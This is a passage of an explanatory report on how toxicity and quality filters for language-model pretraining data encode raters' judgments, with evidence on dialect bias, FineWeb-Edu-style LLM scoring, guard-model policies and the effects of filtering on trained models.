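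The researchers rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's published description to find out whose writing it scores highly. They trained it to distinguish text from Wikipedia, OpenWebText and a collection of books (80 million words each) from random web text (240 million words). Their version classified about 92% of new texts correctly.

They then scored 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suit this test because they are all the same kind of publication, and each school's location can be matched to census data. For the 968 schools with usable data, the table shows how a school's average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, varied with each trait when the others were held constant.

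| Difference between schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely urban, not entirely rural | +6.9 |
| Ten percentage points more adults with a degree | +0.6 |
| Median home value twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public, not private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. Articles from a school of 2,000 students in an urban county where homes cost $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees would score about 12 points higher than articles from a school of 500 in a rural county where homes cost $200,000 and 20% have degrees. Still, all the traits together accounted for only 14% of the variation between schools. Because the figures describe places rather than individual students, they do not show whether the wealthier students at a school wrote the articles that scored well.

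Subject matter had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. The comparison of schools did not control for topic or length, so urban students may score higher partly because they write longer articles or write more about politics. A filter would remove more rural writing either way, but not necessarily because of how rural students use English.

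#### Comparison with other standards

Gururangan and colleagues also checked whether the scores matched what other people consider good writing. They found no significant difference in scores between 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. With samples that large, even a small difference would probably have shown up.

The scores were also only weakly correlated with exam grades. Across 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, the correlation was 0.12, so grades accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in scores. The essay question mattered far more. When the question was whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, essays scored 67 points higher than those on the baseline question.

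Among Pulitzer-winning books, non-fiction and novels scored well, but poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction. The researchers acknowledge that none of these standards is neutral. By 2016, for instance, white authors had won 84% of Pulitzers, and men had also won 84%. Still, a measure of general quality should agree with at least one of the three standards, and this one mostly tracks subject and style.

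### How the choice of texts changes the result

A filter's scores depend on the texts used as examples of good writing. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) compared several filters on 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page. It extracted the site owners' interests, occupations and locations from those pages, then used the filters to score another page from each site. The table shows the occupations most over-represented among the highest-scoring 10% and lowest-scoring 10% of pages. If occupation made no difference, every figure would be about 10%.

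| Texts that counted as good | In the top tenth | In the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Reddit links | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |

These preferences reflect what each set of reference texts contains. Wikipedia has many articles about prizewinners and few about wedding planning, and Reddit users often link to pages about software. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on all the quality classifiers, though the relationship was weak. Topic usually had a stronger effect than a page's continent of origin or whether it came from an individual or an organisation.

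Individuals usually scored higher than organisations, even on the same topic, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Also contrary to their expectations, they found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores. Geography mattered more for the filters that select English text. One of these filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as a page associated with Northern Europe, partly because many Asian sites mix English with another language.

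A filter's scores depend on its method as well as its reference texts. Lucy and colleagues also tested an older method, which scores a page by how well a simple language model trained on Wikipedia predicts it. Its average scores for the 50 topics correlated at only 0.38 with those of the Wikipedia classifier, although both used Wikipedia as the standard.

Developers still use this approach. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) used exam questions, chatbot conversations and Wikipedia-based answers in many languages as examples of good text, and ordinary web text as examples of bad text. They hypothesise that quality can be measured objectively by how much information a text holds and how logically it fits together. As evidence, they report that a classifier trained only on Nordic languages ranked French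 pages much like one trained on French (correlation 0.88).

This shows that the standard carries over between languages, but a preference could carry over just as well. The same team chose the good texts for every language, often from the same collections. The researchers say the classifiers may have learned formatting that those collections share. Two of the exam collections among the good texts, MMLU and Include, also supplied tests for the finished models, which favors a filter that selects text resembling exam questions.

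### The FineWeb-Edu recipe

The other method became widespread after the AI company Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens drawn from the 15 trillion in its general web corpus, FineWeb. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3 70B, rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. The researchers trained a small scorer on 410,000 of these ratings and tested it on the other 50,000.
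3. The small scorer rated every page in FineWeb.
4. The researchers kept the pages that scored at least 3.

The small scorer is there to save money. *LittleLearner* (2026), which applied a similar method to school-level text, estimates that labeling FineWeb-Edu alone with a large model would cost about $46 million at the prices of Google's Gemini Flash.

Llama's instructions tell it to score a page by adding up to five points. A page earns the first for basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements, and the third if it is coherent and introduces concepts from a school curriculum. The fifth requires a page to be perfectly suited to primary or grade school and free of complex content. The researchers chose this level to keep Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as research abstracts. A page's score therefore depends on how useful it is to a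 schoolchild, although the models trained on these pages also serve adults.

The instructions also reward a clear and consistent writing style without specifying whose style counts as clear, which may be one reason FineWeb-Edu contains so little AAE.

The researchers trained small models on data filtered at different cut-offs and chose a cut-off of 3 because it gave the best overall benchmark results. In a longer training run, a model trained on the filtered text scored 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 33% for one trained on unfiltered FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%. The filtered corpus had more text about education and history and less about business, entertainment and travel. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a cut-off of 2 instead of 3 would keep 5.4 trillion tokens, raising the share of FineWeb kept from about 9%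 to 36%.

No step of the recipe uses human ratings. The small scorer reached an F1 score of 82% in identifying pages that Llama had rated 3 or higher. This score measures how well the scorer imitates Llama, and people might have rated the same pages differently.

#### Checking the scores against people

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had three master's students rate each of 100 pages using the same instructions. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than a later Llama model's. On a six-level scale with a cut-off at 3, that gap could change many filtering decisions. But the researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most when reworded, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

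In the same study, a language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two related scorers rose even more. Depending on the scorer, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages failed a cut-off of 3 in their original form but passed it once rewritten. The researchers call this a vulnerability. Some of the increase may be deserved, because the scoring instructions reward good organisation and the rewriting could well have improved the pages' organisation. Either way, two pages with the same information can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off because of how they are written.

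### Later versions of the recipe

Later projects changed the rater, the language or the standard. NVIDIA's software documentation for *stages.text.classifiers.fineweb_edu* describes a scorer trained on the same pages with new ratings from another model, Mixtral. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applied the original instructions to German and added separate ratings for coherence and information value. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) used Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, to rate 320,000 documents for toxicity as well as educational value for a Hindi corpus, and then trained small scorers on the results.

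*Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) shows how easily the standard can change. It rewrote FineWeb-Edu's rules to reward pages useful to medical students and clinicians. A detailed account of drug interactions might lose points under the original rules for being too complex for children, but gain points under the new ones.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) extends English scorers to more than 100 languages. The researchers used a language model to translate about five million web pages into English, then rated the translations with the FineWeb-Edu scorer and another English scorer. They trained a new scorer to predict those ratings from the original text. They conclude that this adaptation adds no regional or cultural bias if the English scorer has none. On a test of cultural knowledge, a model trained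 on pages selected this way answered 61.6% of questions correctly, compared with 61.4% for a model whose pages were selected by a scorer trained on texts in each language.

That test measures what the model knows about different cultures, but it does not show that people in those cultures would have chosen the same pages. The researchers suggest extending the method to toxicity, where this distinction would matter more. A translation can lose the difference between an insult and a joke among friends, and the English scorer would add its own errors, such as Perspective's high score for "You are a Tamilian!".

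### What agreement between models shows

Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, compared scorers based on Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Mistral. Gemma's scorer gave the highest scores on average and Llama's the lowest, so a fixed cut-off of 3 would have kept different amounts of text depending on the model. But the scorers ranked pages in much the same order, with Spearman rank correlations above 0.87. The team therefore kept a set share of pages from each scorer's ranking, such as the top 30%.

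If two scorers' ratings have a correlation of 0.87 and follow a bell curve, and each scorer keeps its top 30% of pages, about 23% of the pages that one keeps will be missing from the other's selection. Ali and colleagues kept only pages that passed all three scorers, so any one scorer could exclude a page.

Part of the agreement comes from how the team built the scorers. All three used the same underlying program to turn a page into numbers, and all three language models had followed FineWeb-Edu's instructions. The team had also picked those models because their rankings matched one set of human ratings, so their rankings would tend to match one another too.

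Those human ratings varied more than the models' rankings might suggest. Fifteen people, mostly from technical fields or English studies, rated 511 English documents, with three ratings for each. Some had misunderstood the task in a pilot, so the team trained them before the main study. At least two of the three raters then gave the same score to 78.5% of documents, but on 14% the highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart. The team examined the documents with the widest gaps and judged their educational value to be highly subjective. It still merged each document's ratings into one score before comparing the models with them, using the majority vote or, if there was none, the average. The team also machine-translated the documents into 35 languages, so the human scores for Maltese or Basque text come from people who read the English originals.

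Toxicity ratings could hide a much deeper division. In the invented example from earlier, 42% of a rater pool called a dialect remark toxic. If three language models have each learned to give the majority's answer, all of them will label it harmless. Their agreement would show only that they learned the same rule, and 42% of the people would still object. Asking one model several times does not help much, because its answers vary due to randomness in text generation, which need not resemble the variation between people.

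The recipe also leaves no record of disagreement between raters when a language model supplies the only rating. A dataset builder who keeps individual human answers can later combine them under another rule, and outsiders can do the same with the answers that Jigsaw published. The method does have one advantage in transparency. Hugging Face published its full instructions and Llama's ratings, so anyone can criticise the standard or apply it again with another model.

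### Whose toxicity ratings models match

There is still little evidence about whose judgments language models reproduce, and it does not point to one group. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared several models' answers, including those of GPT-4o mini, Gemini and Llama, with those of individual human raters. On a dataset about offensive language, the models were more likely to agree with white raters than with others, and less likely to agree with college-educated raters. Within a dataset, different models tended to agree more with the same groups, but those groups differed between datasets. The pattern may therefore come from the texts or the rater pool as much as from the models.

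The models also agreed with people less often when people disagreed more among themselves. Some of that is unavoidable, because if half the raters call a comment offensive, any single answer will match only half of them.

A group's views matter most when they differ from other people's, and groups can also differ in how they judge text written by language models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot replies. On average, men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, so a single model's rating cannot match both groups' averages.

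*Rating the Raters* (2026) measured whether language models became more or less strict when a comment was about a particular group, using a statistical model that separates how hateful a comment is from how strict each rater is. Most of the language models needed stronger evidence to label a comment hateful when it was about gay people. The results for comments about Black people were split. Models with higher general capability scores usually needed stronger evidence, while the less capable ones all needed less. A developer who upgrades to a more capable model could therefore change how a filter treats comments about one group, even if the instructions stay the same.

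These studies used short comments and chatbot replies. A scorer that reads whole web pages might show other patterns.

### Who writes the policy

The guardrails that check chatbot conversations are often language models, called guard models. Some recent ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take a written policy as input along with each text, so an operator can change the definition of harm by editing the policy. Suppose a gay man uses a reclaimed slur about himself. A policy that bans all slurs would block the message, while one that bans only slurs used to demean others would allow it. The model and the message are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the judgment of whoever wrote the policy.

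This is prescriptive labelling with a model instead of a panel of people. When several people apply a rule, their disagreement can reveal that the rule is unclear. A single model returns an answer even when the policy doesn't cover the case, so the policy's author may never learn of the gap. The model's developer also keeps some influence, because the model interprets words such as "demean" as it learned to in training.

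Researchers have also written policies of this kind for pretraining data. For *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) wrote an 8,000-word rulebook for rating documents on 18 properties, including content safety on a five-level scale. They developed it over about two weeks, had several leading language models apply it, and trained small models on their ratings. They have since published ratings of more than three billion documents. Because each property has its own score, a developer can choose to keep a page that is unsafe but well reasoned, which a single quality score does not allow.

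The team checked its small models against Google's Gemini 3 Pro instead of people. It acknowledges that the models may share errors that human raters would expose, and that the rulebook reflects one team's design choices. The commercial services sometimes refused to rate problematic documents, and the team labelled a small number by hand. The providers' own rules therefore determined whether their models could apply the written policy to some of the texts that matter most to a safety filter.

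Changing a policy is also harder for training data than for a guard model. When an operator edits a guard model's policy, the change takes effect on the next message. If a developer has trained a small scorer on a language model's ratings, they must collect new ratings, retrain the scorer and filter the corpus again. This doesn't change any language model already trained on the old selection.

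## What a model trained on filtered data inherits

Researchers can test what a filter does to a language model by training the same model several times on one corpus, filtering the corpus more strictly each time, and comparing the results. Few have done so, because each version needs its own training run. Most of the published evidence comes from two studies from 2021 and one from 2023. Their largest models had about 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and lacked the later training that now shapes how chatbots reply. The studies show that detoxification can have certain effects, but not how large those effects are in the models people use in 2026.

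### Stricter cut-offs and higher loss

Welbl and colleagues trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on Google's C4 corpus and one on each of three filtered versions of it. Perspective cut-offs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. All four models trained for 300,000 steps, so the models trained on filtered data got as much training, but on less varied text.

The researchers then had each model write 25 continuations for each sentence opening they used from RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective, along with each model's loss on C4 text that Perspective scored as very low or high in toxicity. The last row shows results for a smaller model trained on all of C4.

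| Training data | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings | Loss on text scoring below 0.1 | Loss on text scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Cut-off 0.2 | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Cut-off 0.1 | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Cut-off 0.05 | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |
| All of C4, 417 million parameters | – | – | 2.55 | 2.91 |

Filtering reduced toxic output at every cut-off but made the model worse at predicting text. The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the least toxic text (about 19% higher perplexity) and by 0.90 on the most toxic text (about two and a half times the perplexity). The strictly filtered model still did better on ordinary text than a model less than a third its size, but much worse on toxic text. More than half of the increase in loss on toxic text appeared at the mildest cut-off, which removed only 15% of the documents.

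Some of the higher loss on toxic text is intended, because a model that predicts insults badly will also write fewer of them. But the highest-scoring text also includes harmless documents that Perspective flagged by mistake, and a higher loss on those makes the model worse with no benefit.

#### Gaps between groups

Welbl and colleagues also measured loss on Wikipedia sentences about different groups of people. Filtering created some disadvantages that the model trained on all of C4 did not have. That model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for the women. It also raised the loss more for sentences about minority ethnic groups than for those about European Americans. The largest increase was for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best.

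For dialect, however, the original model already had a large gap. Its loss was 5.53 (a perplexity of about 252) on tweets in AAE and 4.77 (about 118) on tweets in white-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. Filtering widened the gap.

These comparisons set each filtered model against one trained on the whole corpus. For the strictest filter, a fairer baseline would be a model trained on a random 22% of C4. Removing text at random could also hurt a rare dialect more than a common one, because the corpus contains fewer examples of it. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the wider gap comes from Perspective's judgments and how much from training on less text.

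#### What loss can miss

A small gap in loss is weak evidence that a filter is fair. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters that screen a model's output. Suppose such a filter lets any given text through with a probability of at least ε. The text's probability then falls to no less than ε times what it was, so over n tokens the loss per token rises by at most

(−ln ε) / n

If ε is 0.01 and a text is 100 tokens long, the limit is 0.046. A filter could therefore make a system up to a hundred times less likely to write about women while barely changing the loss on such a text. This means that a small gap in loss doesn't rule out bias, though a large gap can reveal it. The researchers expect similar problems with filters on training data.

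#### The benefit for both dialects

Human raters also judged the models' continuations of tweets in each dialect, with 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect. After filtering at 0.05, the average share of "toxic" ratings fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for AAE tweets and from 0.10 to 0.04 for white-aligned ones. The standard errors were between 0.02 and 0.04, so neither drop is conclusive on its own. If the samples are independent, the average of the two drops is a little over twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

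The same filter may both harm and help AAE speakers, because it makes the model worse at predicting their dialect but less likely to answer them with abuse.

Developers can get the second effect without filtering the training data. Welbl and colleagues had the original model generate up to four continuations and kept the one to which a separate classifier gave the lowest toxicity score. The rates in the first two columns of the table fell to 31% and 5%, lower than with the strictest training filter.

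### Detoxifying a finished model

Another 2021 study, by Xu and colleagues, used four methods to make GPT-2 medium less toxic after OpenAI had trained it. Only one method trained the model on selected text, by continuing its training on comments that raters had considered non-toxic. Two others, PPLM and GeDi, steered the model's choice of words as it wrote, and the fourth generated ten continuations and returned the least toxic. The study did not filter a pretraining corpus, though others often cite it as evidence about filtered training data. Hartmann and colleagues, for example, cite it when they argue that filtering with Perspective removes minority language from training corpora.

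The researchers measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in AAE, on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, and on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity words. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English. With GeDi at the strongest setting tested, the ratio was almost 400. That ratio shows how large the effect of steering can be, but not the effect of removing documents from a corpus.

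The perplexity results in this study may understate the harm to AAE, because the researchers used Perspective to decide which tweets were non-toxic. Harmless AAE tweets that Perspective flagged by mistake would have been left out of the test, which are the ones a detoxified model is most likely to handle badly.

Crowdworkers then compared the detoxified models' writing with GPT-2's on 50 prompts in each dialect, with three people judging each comparison. All four methods reduced toxicity, but in more than 80% of judgments, crowdworkers rated GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's. Quality was consistently lower for AAE prompts, and every detoxified model tended to go off topic on these prompts.

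Continued training on non-toxic comments, the method most like data filtering, was the only one whose output people did not rate as less fluent than GPT-2's. It still differs from a pretraining filter because it teaches an already trained model the style of news-site comments on top of everything it learned before. The study is good evidence that detoxification can pass a scorer's biases to a model, but weak evidence about how much damage a training-data filter does.

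### Less toxic output, poorer recognition

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, came closer to what developers do. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text, including versions of C4 filtered with Perspective at five cut-offs. They then trained each model further on labelled examples and tested how well it could recognise toxic text and answer general questions. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. The last row shows the result of a reversed filter, which removed the documents with the *lowest* toxicity scores.

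| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

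A model trained on little abusive text generates less of it but is also worse at detecting it, which matters to anyone who wants to use the model for moderation. Further training on labelled examples did not fully make up for the filtered-out text.

The smaller losses in recognition may be noise. The study reports two sets of results for a model trained on unfiltered C4, and the model's score on the same test of offensive language differs between them, at 91.2 and 93.1. That 1.9-point gap is larger than the drop on this test at any cut-off. The loss at the 0.3 cut-off is more convincing, because the score on a set of hateful posts designed to fool classifiers fell from 84.2 to 75.6.

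Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of C4 with a cut-off of 0.5, while Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of C4 documents scored that high. Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 without its usual word-list filter, so it contained more swearing. Toxic documents were also about two and a half times as long as others, which would raise the 24% figure if it measures text rather than documents. It is unclear whether these differences explain the fortyfold gap. A cut-off is evidently a poor guide to how much text a filter removes unless the developer also gives the exact scorer and corpus.

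Quality filtering had the opposite effect on toxic output. Removing the documents least like Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites improved the models' average performance on questions but made their output 7% to 11% more toxic, perhaps partly because books score well for quality but contain a lot of swearing and sex.

#### Is the cause less toxicity or less text?

Longpre and colleagues note that the drop in question answering may simply result from training on less text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested a similar possibility with small models and a small corpus, in which 3.4% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced measured social bias and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance just as much but reduced bias less. So removing toxic text lowered bias in these models, but performance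 fell because they had less text of any kind. The same comparison on a larger corpus would show whether this also holds for dialect gaps.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by keeping the amount of clean text constant. They trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total. They trained each version twice. The more 4chan text in a model's training data, the better it recognised toxicity and the more toxic its output became.

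The researchers then steered the models away from toxicity. They located the patterns of internal activity that distinguish toxic from harmless text, and shifted the activity in the harmless direction as the model generated text. With steering, models trained on C4 plus some 4chan text produced less toxic output than those trained on C4 alone, though adding too much 4chan text reversed the gain. They think a model trained on few examples of toxicity represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, which makes toxicity harder to suppress without side effects.

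This result supports the finding that filtering harms recognition. It also weakens the case for judging a filter by the base model's output, since developers now change the model's behaviour afterwards. But 4chan is an extreme source, so adding it does not show what would happen if a developer restored ordinary dialect writing that a filter had removed by mistake.

These newer experiments used models no larger than those in the older experiments. There is no known replication from 2025 or 2026 of the three original studies on a much larger model, although AI companies may have run such tests without publishing them. The scaling experiments by Mohri and colleagues don't settle the question about dialects either.

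### How much of the dialect gap comes from filtering?

Models still handle AAE less well than standard American English, but filtering is only one of several possible causes. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared texts with the same meaning in both varieties and found unequal treatment at each stage of building and using a model.

- **Tokenization.** Programs that split text into tokens used an average of 0.07 more tokens per word for AAE. Forcing models to read one character at a time did not solve the problem: the accuracy gap between dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four.
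- **Pretraining.** Nine models that had completed only pretraining had a loss about 0.56 higher on reasoning problems in AAE, which makes perplexity about 75% higher. Yang also compared the adjustments that each text would cause if the model trained on it. The two versions of one problem produced less similar adjustments (0.35, where 1 means the same direction) than two unrelated problems in standard English (0.57).
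- **Post-training.** Developers use reward models, which score possible replies, to shape a chatbot's behaviour. Most of the ten that Yang tested had a preference between dialects, but it was small and changed direction with the subject.
- **Use.** Putting reasoning problems into AAE lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, more than translating them or introducing spelling errors did.

The pretraining comparison is less specific to AAE than it sounds. Capitalising letters at random produced a similarity of 0.34, so the measure responds strongly to changes in how a text looks. Yang trained no models, so could not test whether different filtering would shrink the gap. Filtering could contribute to the gap, as could a shortage of AAE on the web.

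A dialect gap in a finished chatbot is therefore evidence that a toxicity filter contributed to it only if the gap is larger than in a comparable unfiltered model. In the experiment by Welbl and colleagues, a loss gap of 0.76 existed before Perspective removed anything. Even that baseline was affected by filtering, because C4's word list had already removed a disproportionate share of AAE documents.

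A toxicity filter's effect also depends on its cut-off. The clearest group differences come from cut-offs of 0.2 and below, which are stricter than Jigsaw advised. According to Longpre and colleagues, Perspective's documentation recommended cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. The copy on the ModsysML site suggests 0.9 or 0.95 for researchers who filter data. In the experiment by Longpre and colleagues, toxic output did not change at 0.95, but fell by 9% at 0.9 and by 52% at 0.3. A developer who chose a cut-off near the top of the recommended range therefore probably changed the model much less than one who chose a cut-off near the bottom. In the comparison by Stranisci and Hardmeier, Perspective at 0.8 also removed far fewer mentions of named people than the quality filters did.

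*SLAyiNG* (2025) also points towards quality filters. It measured how well a one-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma predicts sentences containing queer slang, and compared the results for each term with the scores from Dolma's own filters. The model did worse on terms with low quality scores, while toxicity scores had no significant relation to its performance. This is only a correlation, and informal sentences may be harder to predict regardless of filtering. But if quality filters are responsible, correcting the toxicity ratings would not fix most of the problem.

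### When one scorer filters and grades

Researchers often use Perspective both to choose a model's training data and to measure how toxic the finished model is. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. Perspective's mistakes affect both the training data and the toxicity measurement.

Suppose people read 1,000 outputs from a model before and after a developer filters its training data, and compare their judgments with the scorer's. The numbers in this example are invented.

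| Outputs | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, and the scorer flags them | 50 | 5 |
| Toxic, but the scorer misses them | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless, but the scorer flags them | 10 | 5 |
| Toxicity rate according to the scorer | 6% | 1% |
| Toxicity rate according to people | 7% | 2.5% |

The filter improved the model, but not as much as it improved the model's scores. It did not reduce the 20 abusive outputs that the scorer missed, because the scorer had also missed similar text in the training data. It also halved the number of harmless outputs that resemble abuse. That drop improved the scores, but it may have happened because the model now writes less African American English or mentions gay people less often.

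As truly toxic outputs become rare, a toxicity scorer's mistakes make up more of what it flags, even if the scorer is as accurate as before. For example, the harmless share of flagged outputs might rise from one in six to half. Welbl and colleagues saw a real shift of this kind. After strong detoxification, people judged most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

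Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Perspective to grade output is a limitation. Toxic output fell by 52% at a cut-off of 0.3, but Perspective had both filtered the training data and graded the output. Some of the prompts also came from a collection that Perspective had labelled. Their results on recognising toxicity are less affected by this problem, because those tests used labels from other sources.

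Human raters can evaluate a filtered model without relying on the scorer used to filter its training data. Even after strict filtering, the model produced at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic for 22% of AAE tweets, compared with 14% of white-aligned tweets. Human raters found little difference between the two groups. But their instructions were adapted from Perspective's own, so their judgments were not independent of its definition of toxicity. The researchers also acknowledge that some raters may not have known about reclaimed slurs.

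A second classifier gives less protection against circular evaluation if it was trained on the same ratings as the first. Welbl and colleagues built a separate classifier to filter output so that Perspective would not both filter the text and grade it, but they trained theirs on Jigsaw's Civil Comments data. Hartmann and colleagues want future measurement tools to be independent of the systems they evaluate. Their paper argues from documented cases and a literature survey, and does not measure how much circular evaluation has inflated reported progress.

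### From the raters to the model

The claim that language models inherit raters' judgments through filters joins several findings, each from different researchers using different texts.

| Step | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raters misjudge some harmless AAE | An experiment in which information about dialect changed people's ratings | Some raters may only have become reluctant to criticise |
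| A scorer learns those judgments | Classifiers retrained on corrected labels | A language model made the corrections |
| The filter removes more AAE | Counts of C4 with and without its word list, by Deas and colleagues | A word list does not learn from ratings, and the dialect labels are often wrong |
| The model predicts AAE worse | Models trained on filtered text by Welbl and colleagues | Very low cut-offs, and no comparison with random removal |
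| People get worse results | Crowdworkers' comparisons by Xu and colleagues | None of the methods filtered a pretraining corpus |

Experimental or direct evidence supports each step, but the chain as a whole is an inference. An effect can shrink at every step, so a clear difference between two groups of raters might not measurably change a model.

No published study appears to have tested the whole chain from raters to trained model. Doing so would require changing only who rates the texts, or only the rule that combines their ratings, then filtering a corpus with each resulting scorer and training a language model on each filtered corpus.

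In the closest experiment, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used people's ratings of chatbot replies to adjust seven finished models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, without filtering their training data. Models adjusted with women's ratings produced slightly less toxic replies than those adjusted with men's, a difference of 0.035 in the toxicity score. The rule for handling disagreement among raters had a larger effect. Using every rating separately lowered the score by 0.242, using the average lowered it by 0.229, using the majority vote lowered it by 0.158, and using only replies on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039.

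Part of that difference may come from the amount of data. Raters disagreed about 85% of the replies, so requiring full agreement left about 260 of 1,761 replies, while keeping every rating provided 5,475 examples. But averaging, which also produces one label per reply, did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the number of examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A single language model, GPT-4o mini, graded all the results, so "less toxic" reflects its standard and not that of any group of raters.

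Ali and colleagues show that the choice of raters and of aggregation rule can change a model when the ratings are used to train it directly. In a pretraining filter, the ratings affect the model indirectly, through a scorer and a cut-off applied to documents the raters never saw.

The missing experiment looks feasible at a small scale. Goyal and colleagues' dataset already contains ratings of the same comments by African American, LGBTQ and control raters, enough to train a separate scorer for each pool. Li and colleagues trained each of their one-billion-parameter models in under 12 hours on 16 GPUs. Researchers could use each scorer to remove the same share of a corpus, make another version with random removals, and train a model on each version at least twice to measure the noise. Members of all three pools could then judge the models' replies, so that no single scorer or group sets the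 standard.

If the models differed from each other by more than repeated runs of the same model do, that would show that the raters' judgments still affect the finished model. If they did not, researchers should look instead at the cut-off, the quality filters and the choice of sources.

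## Scorers that keep raters' disagreement

An ordinary toxicity scorer learns one label per text. If its developer later decides that the majority vote treated some raters unfairly, they can't use the scorer to correct this, because it contains no record of who disagreed. The methods in this section learn from the separate ratings, and most let the developer choose how to combine the raters' answers after training. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works and describes a gradual move from methods like Dawid and Skene's, which assume one true label, to models that learn from separate ratings.

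### Soft labels

To learn from soft labels, the scorer reads a text that a share q of its raters called toxic and gives a probability p. Training adjusts the scorer to reduce the cross-entropy

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals q. Suppose two of three raters call a comment toxic. A majority label sets q to 1, and a soft label sets it to 2/3.

| Scorer's prediction p | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
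|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2/3 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.03 |

A near-certain prediction can have a low loss under the majority label, but under the soft label its loss is higher than that of a 50% prediction. The soft-label loss equals the average of the losses on the three separate ratings, so a developer who uses every rating as its own training example gets the same result, as long as each text has the same number of ratings.

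Soft labels are easy to adopt because they require no information about the raters and no change to the scorer. But they don't record who objected, so even a perfect soft-label scorer could not remove the invented insult to group B while keeping the dialect remark.

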